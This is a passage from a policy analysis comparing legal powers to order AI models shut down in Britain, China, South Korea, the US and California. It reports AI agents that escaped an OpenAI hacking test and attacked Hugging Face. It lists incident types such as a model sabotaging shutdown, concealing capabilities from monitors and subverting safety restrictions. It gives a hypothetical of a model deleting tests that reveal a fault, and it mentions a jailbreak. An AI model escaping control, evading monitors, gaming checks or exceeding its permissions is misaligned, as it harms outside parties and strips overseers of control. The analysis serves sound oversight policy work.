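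The proposal adapts powers that Britain used to restrict the Chinese company Huawei's equipment in 5G networks, but with more secrecy (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The government would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order or name the supplier in the published notice. Ministers would normally have to consult the supplier beforehand, but could skip this on national-security grounds. In that case, Marlow might lose its British customers without learning that there was an order to challenge.

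Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a right of appeal to a specialist tribunal, which would decide for itself whether the minister was right. Appeals would be limited to penalties and findings that an organisation had disobeyed a direction. Anyone challenging the direction itself would still have to use judicial review, in which a court mainly considers whether the minister acted lawfully.

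### The amendment on last-resort shutdowns

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an explicit shutdown power in new clause 12, with the support of 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations empowering a minister to shut down a data centre or an AI system running there.

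The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of a relevant network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

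Sobel's amendment had unusually detailed provisions for making an order work. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. Failure to comply would have been a crime, and officials could have gained the power to close premises or turn systems off themselves. Operators could have asked the High Court to cancel such action by officials or award compensation. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. Before a data centre could reopen, the amendment would have required an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence.

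The amendment might not have covered the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July, even though it was written for that kind of emergency. The emergency had to involve a system "used or deployed" by a data centre, which the amendment defined as one available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain. An experimental model that only its developer's staff could use would not seem to qualify.

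Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported the clause in the June debate, arguing that the country had to be able to switch off dangerous systems "but currently we cannot". This overstates the legal problem, since the Civil Contingencies Act probably allows a shutdown. Her point about preparation is stronger, because emergency regulations made overnight cannot give a data centre equipment or trained staff it lacks.

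The minister replied that the bill's power of direction already dealt with such threats, and encouraged supporters to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risks. MPs did not vote on new clause 12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments that were put to a vote, and the clause is not among them.

### The British government's position in late 2026

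Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that, by early September, British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks. Members of the House of Lords were also calling for an emergency kill switch. The main objection in Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, was that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A British order cannot keep a model in Virginia running if the US government wants it shut down, as Britain's AI Security Institute discovered in June.

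On 19 October the government proposed another amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that do not cooperate. The two descriptions are compatible, since the first covers the amendment's purpose and the second covers its powers. Neither article mentions an order to shut a model down.

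Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that more regulation could delay access to them. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. This is a real drawback, but the figure does not measure how much the new clause would add to it, because the government had only just proposed the clause.

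On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes.

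The first aim implies some ability to stop a model, but the announcement does not specify who should have it or when they should use it. G20 agreements are political promises, so the compact would not by itself give anyone the power to issue orders. In the same announcement, Burnham said the government "will pass" the cyber bill, with a further amendment to come.

### China's power to suspend services

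China has had a specific power to suspend AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Under Article 21, regulators punish a provider under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information where those apply. Otherwise, regulators can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

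Article 14 of the measures also requires providers to act without an order. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Providers could often meet this duty while leaving the model running.

In 2024, local regulators in Chongqing used the power to suspend to make an AI writing website switch off text generation for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. The case was small and involved a website rather than the developer of a leading model.

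If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, have other organisations take technical measures against it. In practice this means blocking access from inside China, though the service can keep running elsewhere.

The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. If Marlow were based in Beijing and Heron's agents escaped from an internal test, regulators would need another law.

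China's Cybersecurity Law could provide a power to order a shutdown. It lets authorities require a network operator to remove a security danger and stop it from spreading, and it allows heavier sanctions, including suspension of business, for some violations. A broader provision, Article 58 before the law's 2025 amendment, lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area when a major incident makes them necessary to protect national security or public order. Such restrictions have a precedent, since China cut off most internet access in the Xinjiang region for about ten months from July 2009, before this law existed. There is no known case of the provision being used against an AI model. Like its American counterpart, it would not stop a model running inside an isolated data centre.

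China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new article provides for state support for AI research and for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not create a power to order a shutdown. Cutting off electricity may be a more direct route. The Emergency Response Law lets authorities control equipment and power supplies in a specified area during a public-security incident, a category meant for events such as riots and terrorist attacks.

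### Chinese guidance on losing control

Official Chinese guidance discusses runaway AI more directly than China's binding laws do. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee helped publish in September 2025, treats loss of human control as a serious risk. It recommends that people keep the final say over important decisions and that developers build in ways to intervene in extreme situations. A company would not break the law merely by ignoring this advice.

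China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also includes AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan sets out how government bodies should organise their response, but officials would still need a power from the Emergency Response Law, the Cybersecurity Law or another statute to compel a company to stop a model.

The distinction matters less in China than it would in Britain, because companies often follow informal instructions from regulators. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, several leading Chinese chatbots, run by competing companies, stopped answering questions about photographs nationwide during exam hours to prevent cheating. Regulators published no order, so it is unclear whether they asked for this or the companies chose to do it themselves.

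### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The article covers breaches of certain rules, including those on labelling AI-generated content, the safety of the largest models and safeguards for AI in sensitive uses such as healthcare and hiring.

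The safety requirements apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold California chose. The developer of such a model must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The act also covers foreign companies whose conduct affects South Korean users, so it would apply to Marlow.

An order under Article 40 must aim to end the violation. If Marlow had failed to assess Heron's risks, the minister could order it to do so. The minister might also try to suspend Heron until Marlow had finished the assessment, but Marlow could argue that this went further than the violation justified. If Heron became dangerous even though Marlow had met every duty, the article would provide no basis for an order.

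Disobeying carries a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a large developer could treat as a minor expense. The government also promised companies that it would not impose fines for at least a year. There is no public sign that the minister has ordered anyone to halt a model under the act.

### DeepSeek's suspension in South Korea

South Korea's best-known interruption of an AI service involved privacy law and came a year before the act took effect. DeepSeek launched its chatbot app there in January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, asked DeepSeek how it handled users' data and found shortcomings in the company's privacy policy and its data sharing with other companies.

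The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it made improvements. DeepSeek agreed, acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to South Korean law, and stopped new downloads on 15 February. The suspension was formally voluntary, but the commission could have followed up with a binding order. Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets it order a company to stop a violation or temporarily stop processing personal data.

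People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they had typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped.

It is unclear why DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's commission than it had with Italy's regulator two weeks earlier. One possible reason is that the commission asked for less, since DeepSeek only had to temporarily stop adding new users.

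### How the three countries compare

Britain's emergency regulations have the broadest trigger because they depend on the danger, not on whether a company has broken a rule. China's suspension power and South Korea's Article 40 normally require a violation, so they are better suited to an unsafe or unlawful service than to a model that behaves dangerously despite its developer's precautions.

China can probably act fastest in practice, since regulators can give informal instructions and follow them with formal sanctions. Britain could also act within hours, but ministers would be using emergency regulations for the first time. South Korean officials must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond, though they can skip these steps if public safety requires urgent action.

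Companies can go to court in all three countries, but suing does not automatically suspend an order in any of them. Britain also holds an early vote in Parliament. In South Korea, a judge can suspend an order if it threatens harm that would be hard to repair. Chinese law also allows administrative appeals. However, China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a developer would have little hope of defeating an order that the leadership considered important.

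| Power | Trigger | Speed | Review | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Serious emergency and urgent need | Hours | Parliament within seven days of receiving the regulations; courts | None |
| UK: cyber bill, clause 43 (not yet law) | National-security risk from a compromised or threatened network | Potentially hours | Judicial review | None |
| China: generative AI measures, Article 21 | Refusal to correct a violation, or a serious case | No fixed period | Administrative appeal; courts | Writing website suspended for 15 days in 2024 |
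| China: Cybersecurity Law, regional network restrictions | National security or public order in a major incident | Potentially hours | Little independent review | None known |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 40 | Breach of listed duties | Usually weeks; faster if urgent | Courts can suspend the order | None known |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 64 | Breach of privacy law | Usually weeks; faster if urgent | Courts can suspend the order | DeepSeek agreed to suspend downloads without an order |

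## What new shutdown powers are being proposed in the United States?

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor California had passed a law that lets officials order an AI model shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its sponsors presented it as a response to the June dispute over Anthropic's models and a July attack by OpenAI's models, but its text probably does not cover the dispute and might not cover the attack. California's governor wants a similar power for the state. Other federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models but differ on whether officials or a judge would decide.

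### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The test used a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

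Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The attack did limited immediate damage, but lawmakers cite it because observers regard it as the first real case of an AI developer losing control of its models, and because the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The models also attacked a company that had no part in the test, without OpenAI's knowledge. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in August that continuing hacks by rogue agents made a law more urgent. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes him as saying that advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies.

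Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's prompts in this internal test pushed the models towards advanced hacking. This complicates the legal response, because it means OpenAI had told its models to hack something, though not Hugging Face.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same sum but also set a minimum number of arithmetic operations. The House bill has no such minimum, so a model could fall outside it because computing had become cheaper.

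A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system or something built on it, offers the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or a similar route, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Marlow would qualify if Heron had earned $600 million last year. The bank that built a purchasing agent on Heron would not qualify, because it doesn't sell the agent to anyone. A large software company that sold a service built on Heron might also qualify, because the bill covers operators of systems that incorporate someone else's model.

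It is unclear how the revenue condition applies to new models. It refers to revenue from "such technology", which could mean one system or all the large AI systems a company sells. If it means one system, a model released in June 2026 would have no revenue from 2025, so the bill would not cover its developer for that model until January 2027 at the earliest. The newest and most capable models would then be exempt when officials knew least about them. If it means all of the company's large systems, the bill would cover a leading developer from the day it released a new model. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a company fighting an order would argue for the first.

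The Department of Homeland Security could decide which companies and technology the bill covers. Acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, it would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems and how companies make their model weights available.

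### What companies would have to be able to do

The department would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring covered companies to be able to take the bill's four actions: stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular users and shutting the technology down. The list does not mention training, which SB 1047 included in its definition of a full shutdown.

Suspending particular users is the most precise of these controls. The company would have to be able to cut off any account or pattern of use that it or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a crime or a breach of the terms of service. If criminals were using Heron to write attack code, Marlow could close their accounts and keep serving the hospital's doctors. Suspending particular users would not have been enough for Anthropic in June, because it could not sort its users by nationality.

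In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework, with measures that match the severity and immediacy of a risk:

- slowing down the model, limiting access to it or reducing its computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

The last measure is the most useful addition to older proposals. If Heron helps dispatch ambulances, Marlow could transfer that work to last year's version before switching the new one off. The Secretary must consider the framework but does not have to adopt it, and could issue a rule that contains only the four basic capabilities. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

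The binding rule is due after 90 days, but the department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies could have to comply three months before the government advised them how. The power to issue orders does not depend on the rule and would apply as soon as the bill became law, so at first officials could order a company to take a step that it was not yet required to be able to take.

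### What would count as a covered incident

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds, all of which must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
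- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

Of the grounds for a shutdown order, only unintended conduct has to cause harm on a stated scale. A single act of concealment would be enough, even if nobody was hurt.

Loss of control is broader still. The bill's definition covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if this creates no risk, although Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as subverting a monitor, changing safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but they do not limit the definition. Suppose a programmer asks Heron to fix a faulty program, and Heron deletes the tests that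 reveal the fault. Heron has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and Marlow would have to report this within 15 days of learning about it. Models take such shortcuts often enough that the department could receive a great many reports about trivial events.

Any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is the main protection against an excessive response. A court would be unlikely to accept a total shutdown over some deleted tests.

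The trigger also requires that an incident has already happened, so the Secretary could not act on a warning alone. Brad Carson, the president of a group that supports the bill, said in the sponsors' press release that it would let the government act when a system posed "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That overstates the power to give orders, because the bill uses "credible risk" only for the graduated framework, which concerns what companies must be able to do. If a tester proved that Heron could design a new pathogen, but Heron had never concealed anything or departed from its instructions, the Secretary would have no basis for an order.

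### From the order to the court

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would have no right to be heard first. The order could include any of the four basic actions. The list is not exclusive, so the Secretary could probably also order something milder, such as disabling Heron's internet access.

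Suppose Heron's agents begin interfering with a power company's controls on a Sunday, and Marlow receives a shutdown order at nine on Monday morning. Marlow must carry out the order. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve Heron's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system has been operating), tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the department that it has complied. Because operators and users must be told, the order could not stay private the way the June letter to Anthropic at first did. CISA would check Marlow's compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review.

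Marlow would have 48 hours, until nine on Wednesday, to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the petition would fail automatically if no decision came. If Marlow used the full 48 hours, Heron could be off for a week before the petition was decided or failed.

Marlow would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and the bill does not require it to finish the department's process first. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no special test for suspending an order, so Marlow would have to rely on the court's general powers. In April, the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, but Marlow could show greater harm than Anthropic.

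Only the company that received the order can challenge it in the appeals court. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would need another basis for a lawsuit.

The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, including the incident that prompted it and the actions it required, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no limit on how long an order can last and no conditions for restarting a model. If Marlow repaired the fault in Heron within three days, it would still have no right to a new decision and would have to wait until the Secretary or a court chose to make one.

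### Would the bill have covered the June dispute?

Lieu and Moran said their bill addresses the problems caused by both recent incidents. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the bill would probably not have given the government a better power in that case.

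The dispute arose from a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Such testing usually counts as red-teaming, which the bill defines as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. Even if the researchers' testing was too informal to meet that definition, it caused neither deaths nor $100 million in damage. There is no public evidence that Fable 5 resisted a shutdown or hid anything from a monitor.

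The government's remaining argument would have been loss of control. Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to refuse certain requests, and with the jailbreak it complied with some of them, so in a sense it acted against its developer's instructions. But it was also doing what its user asked, which is close to the opposite of pursuing its own aims. The argument would be stronger if officials could prove their suspicion that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, because that use would have happened outside any test. They have not published proof.

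Both models were also too new to have earned any revenue in 2025. If the $500 million condition applies to each system separately, Anthropic was not a covered company for either.

If the bill had applied, officials could have issued a better order, telling Anthropic to disable the capability at issue while it trained a new classifier. Anthropic would not have had to work out who was a foreigner. But the bill does not repeal or limit export controls, so the Commerce Department could still send the same letter whenever Homeland Security had no covered incident to rely on.

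### Would it have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

The exclusion for testing is a more serious problem here because the attack began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points this out, and also notes that one of the models was unreleased.

The government could reasonably reply that red-teaming must take place "in a controlled environment", and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. On this view, the test ended when the agents escaped, and what they did afterwards was not part of it. OpenAI could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing". The bill does not define that phrase or tie it to a controlled environment, and the evaluation was still running when the attack took place.

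A court could accept either reading. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose much better, since a law on loss of control would be of little use if it did not cover a model that had escaped. But the daily fines are large, and judges are reluctant to punish a company under an unclear rule.

The government would still have to show that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred. The damage was probably well below $100 million. Loss of control is the most obvious kind to claim, but OpenAI had instructed its models to find and exploit weaknesses, so it could argue that the agents pursued the goal it had given them and only chose a forbidden target. Officials would have the stronger argument, which is that OpenAI never intended an attack on another company and that the agents subverted a safety restriction by breaking out of the test.

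The unreleased model had no customers or revenue, so it could not by itself make OpenAI a covered company. But OpenAI sells other large systems. If those made it a covered company, the text would arguably apply to all its large systems, released or not, because the duty to be able to stop inference extends to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and covered technology is defined only by its computing cost.

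The dates help explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The exclusion was presumably meant for ordinary safety tests, in which researchers try to provoke a model into sabotage or deception. Without it, a company would have to tell the government every time researchers succeeded, and would have a reason to test less.

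Congress could keep that benefit by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. The department could not make this change itself, because it can update the definitions related to companies and technology but not those of incidents or red-teaming.

Even with a better definition, a shutdown order might have come too late. The attack lasted two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it only later, and then halted the relevant work without an order. The bill would have given the company another 15 days to tell the government. Better monitoring would have done more than a shutdown power to stop those agents, though the power would have mattered if OpenAI had refused to halt.

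### How large are the fines?

A company that failed to maintain the required capabilities, or broke another of the bill's general duties, could pay up to $2 million for each day of the violation. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The Secretary could impose either penalty only after notice and a hearing, and would have to consider the company's good faith, its earlier violations and the seriousness of the current one. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

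The maximum fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous for a company that only just meets the revenue condition. Annual revenue of $500 million is about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be almost 15 times the company's daily revenue. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion, or $20 million a day, could pay the maximum fine and still have revenue left from the model.

The leading developers are far above it. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, or about $274 million a day. If the two companies split that equally, each would earn about $137 million a day, and the maximum fine would be roughly 15% of that.

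This comparison overstates how much a company would gain by disobeying. Running a model costs money, so the profit from keeping it on is much smaller than the revenue. A company that shut down its newest model would also keep some of its customers by moving them to an older one, as Anthropic did in June. But if the newest model were well ahead of its competitors, the company might accept a fine of this size for a week or two while it argued with the government.

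Under the bill's stronger sanction, the Secretary could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal judge for "appropriate relief", presumably including an injunction backed by fines for contempt. The Attorney General could also go to court before a violation if the Secretary believed one was about to occur. Going to court would bring back some of the delay that the emergency power is meant to avoid.

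### The bill's prospects

At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants it passed before then and has said this "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

That seems unlikely in the time left, but the bill's chances may improve afterwards. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, the party's fourth-highest House leadership position, on 18 November, and they will control the House from January. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a shutdown capability. It is easy to agree that companies should be able to switch off their own products, and the question does not measure how many voters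 want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when that happens.

### California's executive order

Newsom issued an executive order on the subject on 18 September 2026, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He told the state's Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to work.

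One possible change was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent verification organisation would regularly check was working. These organisations are private bodies that the state will certify to assess AI systems, under a law Newsom signed earlier that month. Another possible change was to add a range of loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report. The order specifically mentions incidents that large developers had recently disclosed, so California intended from the start to cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

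Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. The shutdown duty was easy to revive because he had not criticised it in his veto message. The order also added outside checks on the switch itself, whereas SB 1047 would have had auditors check a developer's compliance in general. The order did not yet require anyone to build a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

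### California's November report

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former executive at Google and Twitter. The agency also consulted California's Office of Emergency Services.

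The report recommends requiring developers to be able to shut down their models and creating a power to give orders. Developers would have to prepare procedures for containing risks and shutting down their models, and an independent body would verify those procedures, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Large developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut a model down in an emergency. A demonstration is a better test than a written plan because a control that a company describes on paper may fail when used.

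State officials could then order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Officials would have to consider the system dangerous. Neither account gives a numerical threshold for harm like the one in the House bill, identifies the official who would decide, or gives a date for court review.

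A company would have some protection even if the eventual law did not mention courts. The Supreme Court held in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908) that a city did not have to hold a hearing before seizing food it believed to be rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. By the same reasoning, California could probably shut down a dangerous model before hearing from its developer, but would have to give the developer a real chance to challenge the decision soon afterwards. A frontier model is worth much more than food in a cold store, so a judge might well expect that chance to come within days.

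Requiring a refusal makes the state's power a last resort. If Heron's agents attacked the power grid, California would first tell Marlow to stop them, and could issue an order only if Marlow refused. This protects careful companies from sudden orders, but it could delay a shutdown by hours if Marlow disputed the facts or promised to act and did not. The power would have had no effect in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI stopped when it found out. In the June dispute, the White House and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had refused anything. California's legislature would therefore need to define refusal, perhaps by giving companies a fixed number of hours to respond.

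The report's proposal to shorten the usual deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours might matter more. The report also recommends letting the state limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, a power with no equivalent in the AI Kill Switch Act. Such limits would restrict work inside a company before any model was released.

The scheme depends heavily on the verifiers. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. The report suggests that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for certifying verifiers, so a verified kill switch is unlikely to exist before then.

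Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. A law they passed in 2027 would normally take effect at the start of 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

Voters could also create such a power directly. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed ballot initiative would let a new commission issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm" and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a model's capabilities. The office reviews initiatives before their supporters collect signatures, so the measure may not reach a ballot. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the proposal would allow an order before any incident occurred.

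### Other federal proposals to block a model

Three broader proposals in Congress include a power to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in advance. Officials could therefore respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but their decisions would be harder to predict, which was one of the complaints about the June export order.

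Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on developers by requiring them to get officials' approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would have made little difference in either of the summer's cases. Officials had apparently approved Fable 5 after a review, then changed their minds within three days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that did not require a release.

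The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to covering that test. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a dangerous experiment before it went wrong. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, relies on a deployment ban instead of a shutdown order. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme or be barred from deploying them. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The ban would apply only to developers that did not cooperate with the tests, so a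 company that took part and got alarming results would not automatically have to withdraw its model.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require companies to submit models to the National Security Agency for review and penalize those that did not, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It would replace the voluntary review that the White House set up in June. The agency could stop a release only if the Act also required companies to follow its reviewers' decisions.

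Anthropic has drafted its own proposal, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would fill one gap in current law, since officials who want a restraining order today must first find a legal claim that fits. But the standard is high, and on the public evidence, neither the jailbreak of Fable 5 nor the attack on Hugging Face would have met it. Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable, since it had just faced an order issued with little explanation and no hearing, and it also serves the company's commercial interest.

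| Proposal | Who could block or halt a model | Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | In a House committee |
| California's November report | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Recommendation; no law |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Federal government, with a new Commerce regulator | The model is dangerous; no binding safety standards | Not passed |
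| MONITOR Act | Federal government, with a new Commerce regulator | No release of an advanced model without approval | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government, with a new Commerce regulator | The model is dangerous; limits on capability growth also possible | Discussion draft |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Ban applies by law | Developer does not take part in federal testing | Not passed |
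| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |

### Whether Congress would override California

A federal law could override parts of California's plans. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The emergency power to shut down a model might survive because it falls outside those areas. But the bill would probably block the audits that would verify the shutdown controls and the reports officials would use to decide when a shutdown is needed. California could then have the power to order a shutdown but little reliable information on which to base that decision.

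Trahan published a summary of a different approach on 19 November. Her revision would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law would. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace state rules if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further. His bill overrides state law only on public access to the information companies submit. If it passed and California created its own power, either government could order Marlow to switch Heron off. If both did, Marlow could not safely restart it until both had lifted their orders.

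## Which copies of a model can a shutdown order reach?

A shutdown order binds people and companies, so it stops a copy of a model only if someone within the government's jurisdiction controls that copy and obeys. An American order can reach most use of a model that runs only on the servers of its American developer and a few American cloud companies. It cannot recall published or stolen weights, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. An order that reaches only some copies may still stop a runaway system in one company's data centre, but it does much less against criminals who can switch to another model.

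### Copies that Marlow runs itself

Suppose the US government has a valid power to order Heron shut down everywhere. By now a cloud company also sells access to Heron, the Pentagon has installed its own copy, and a thief has stolen the weights.

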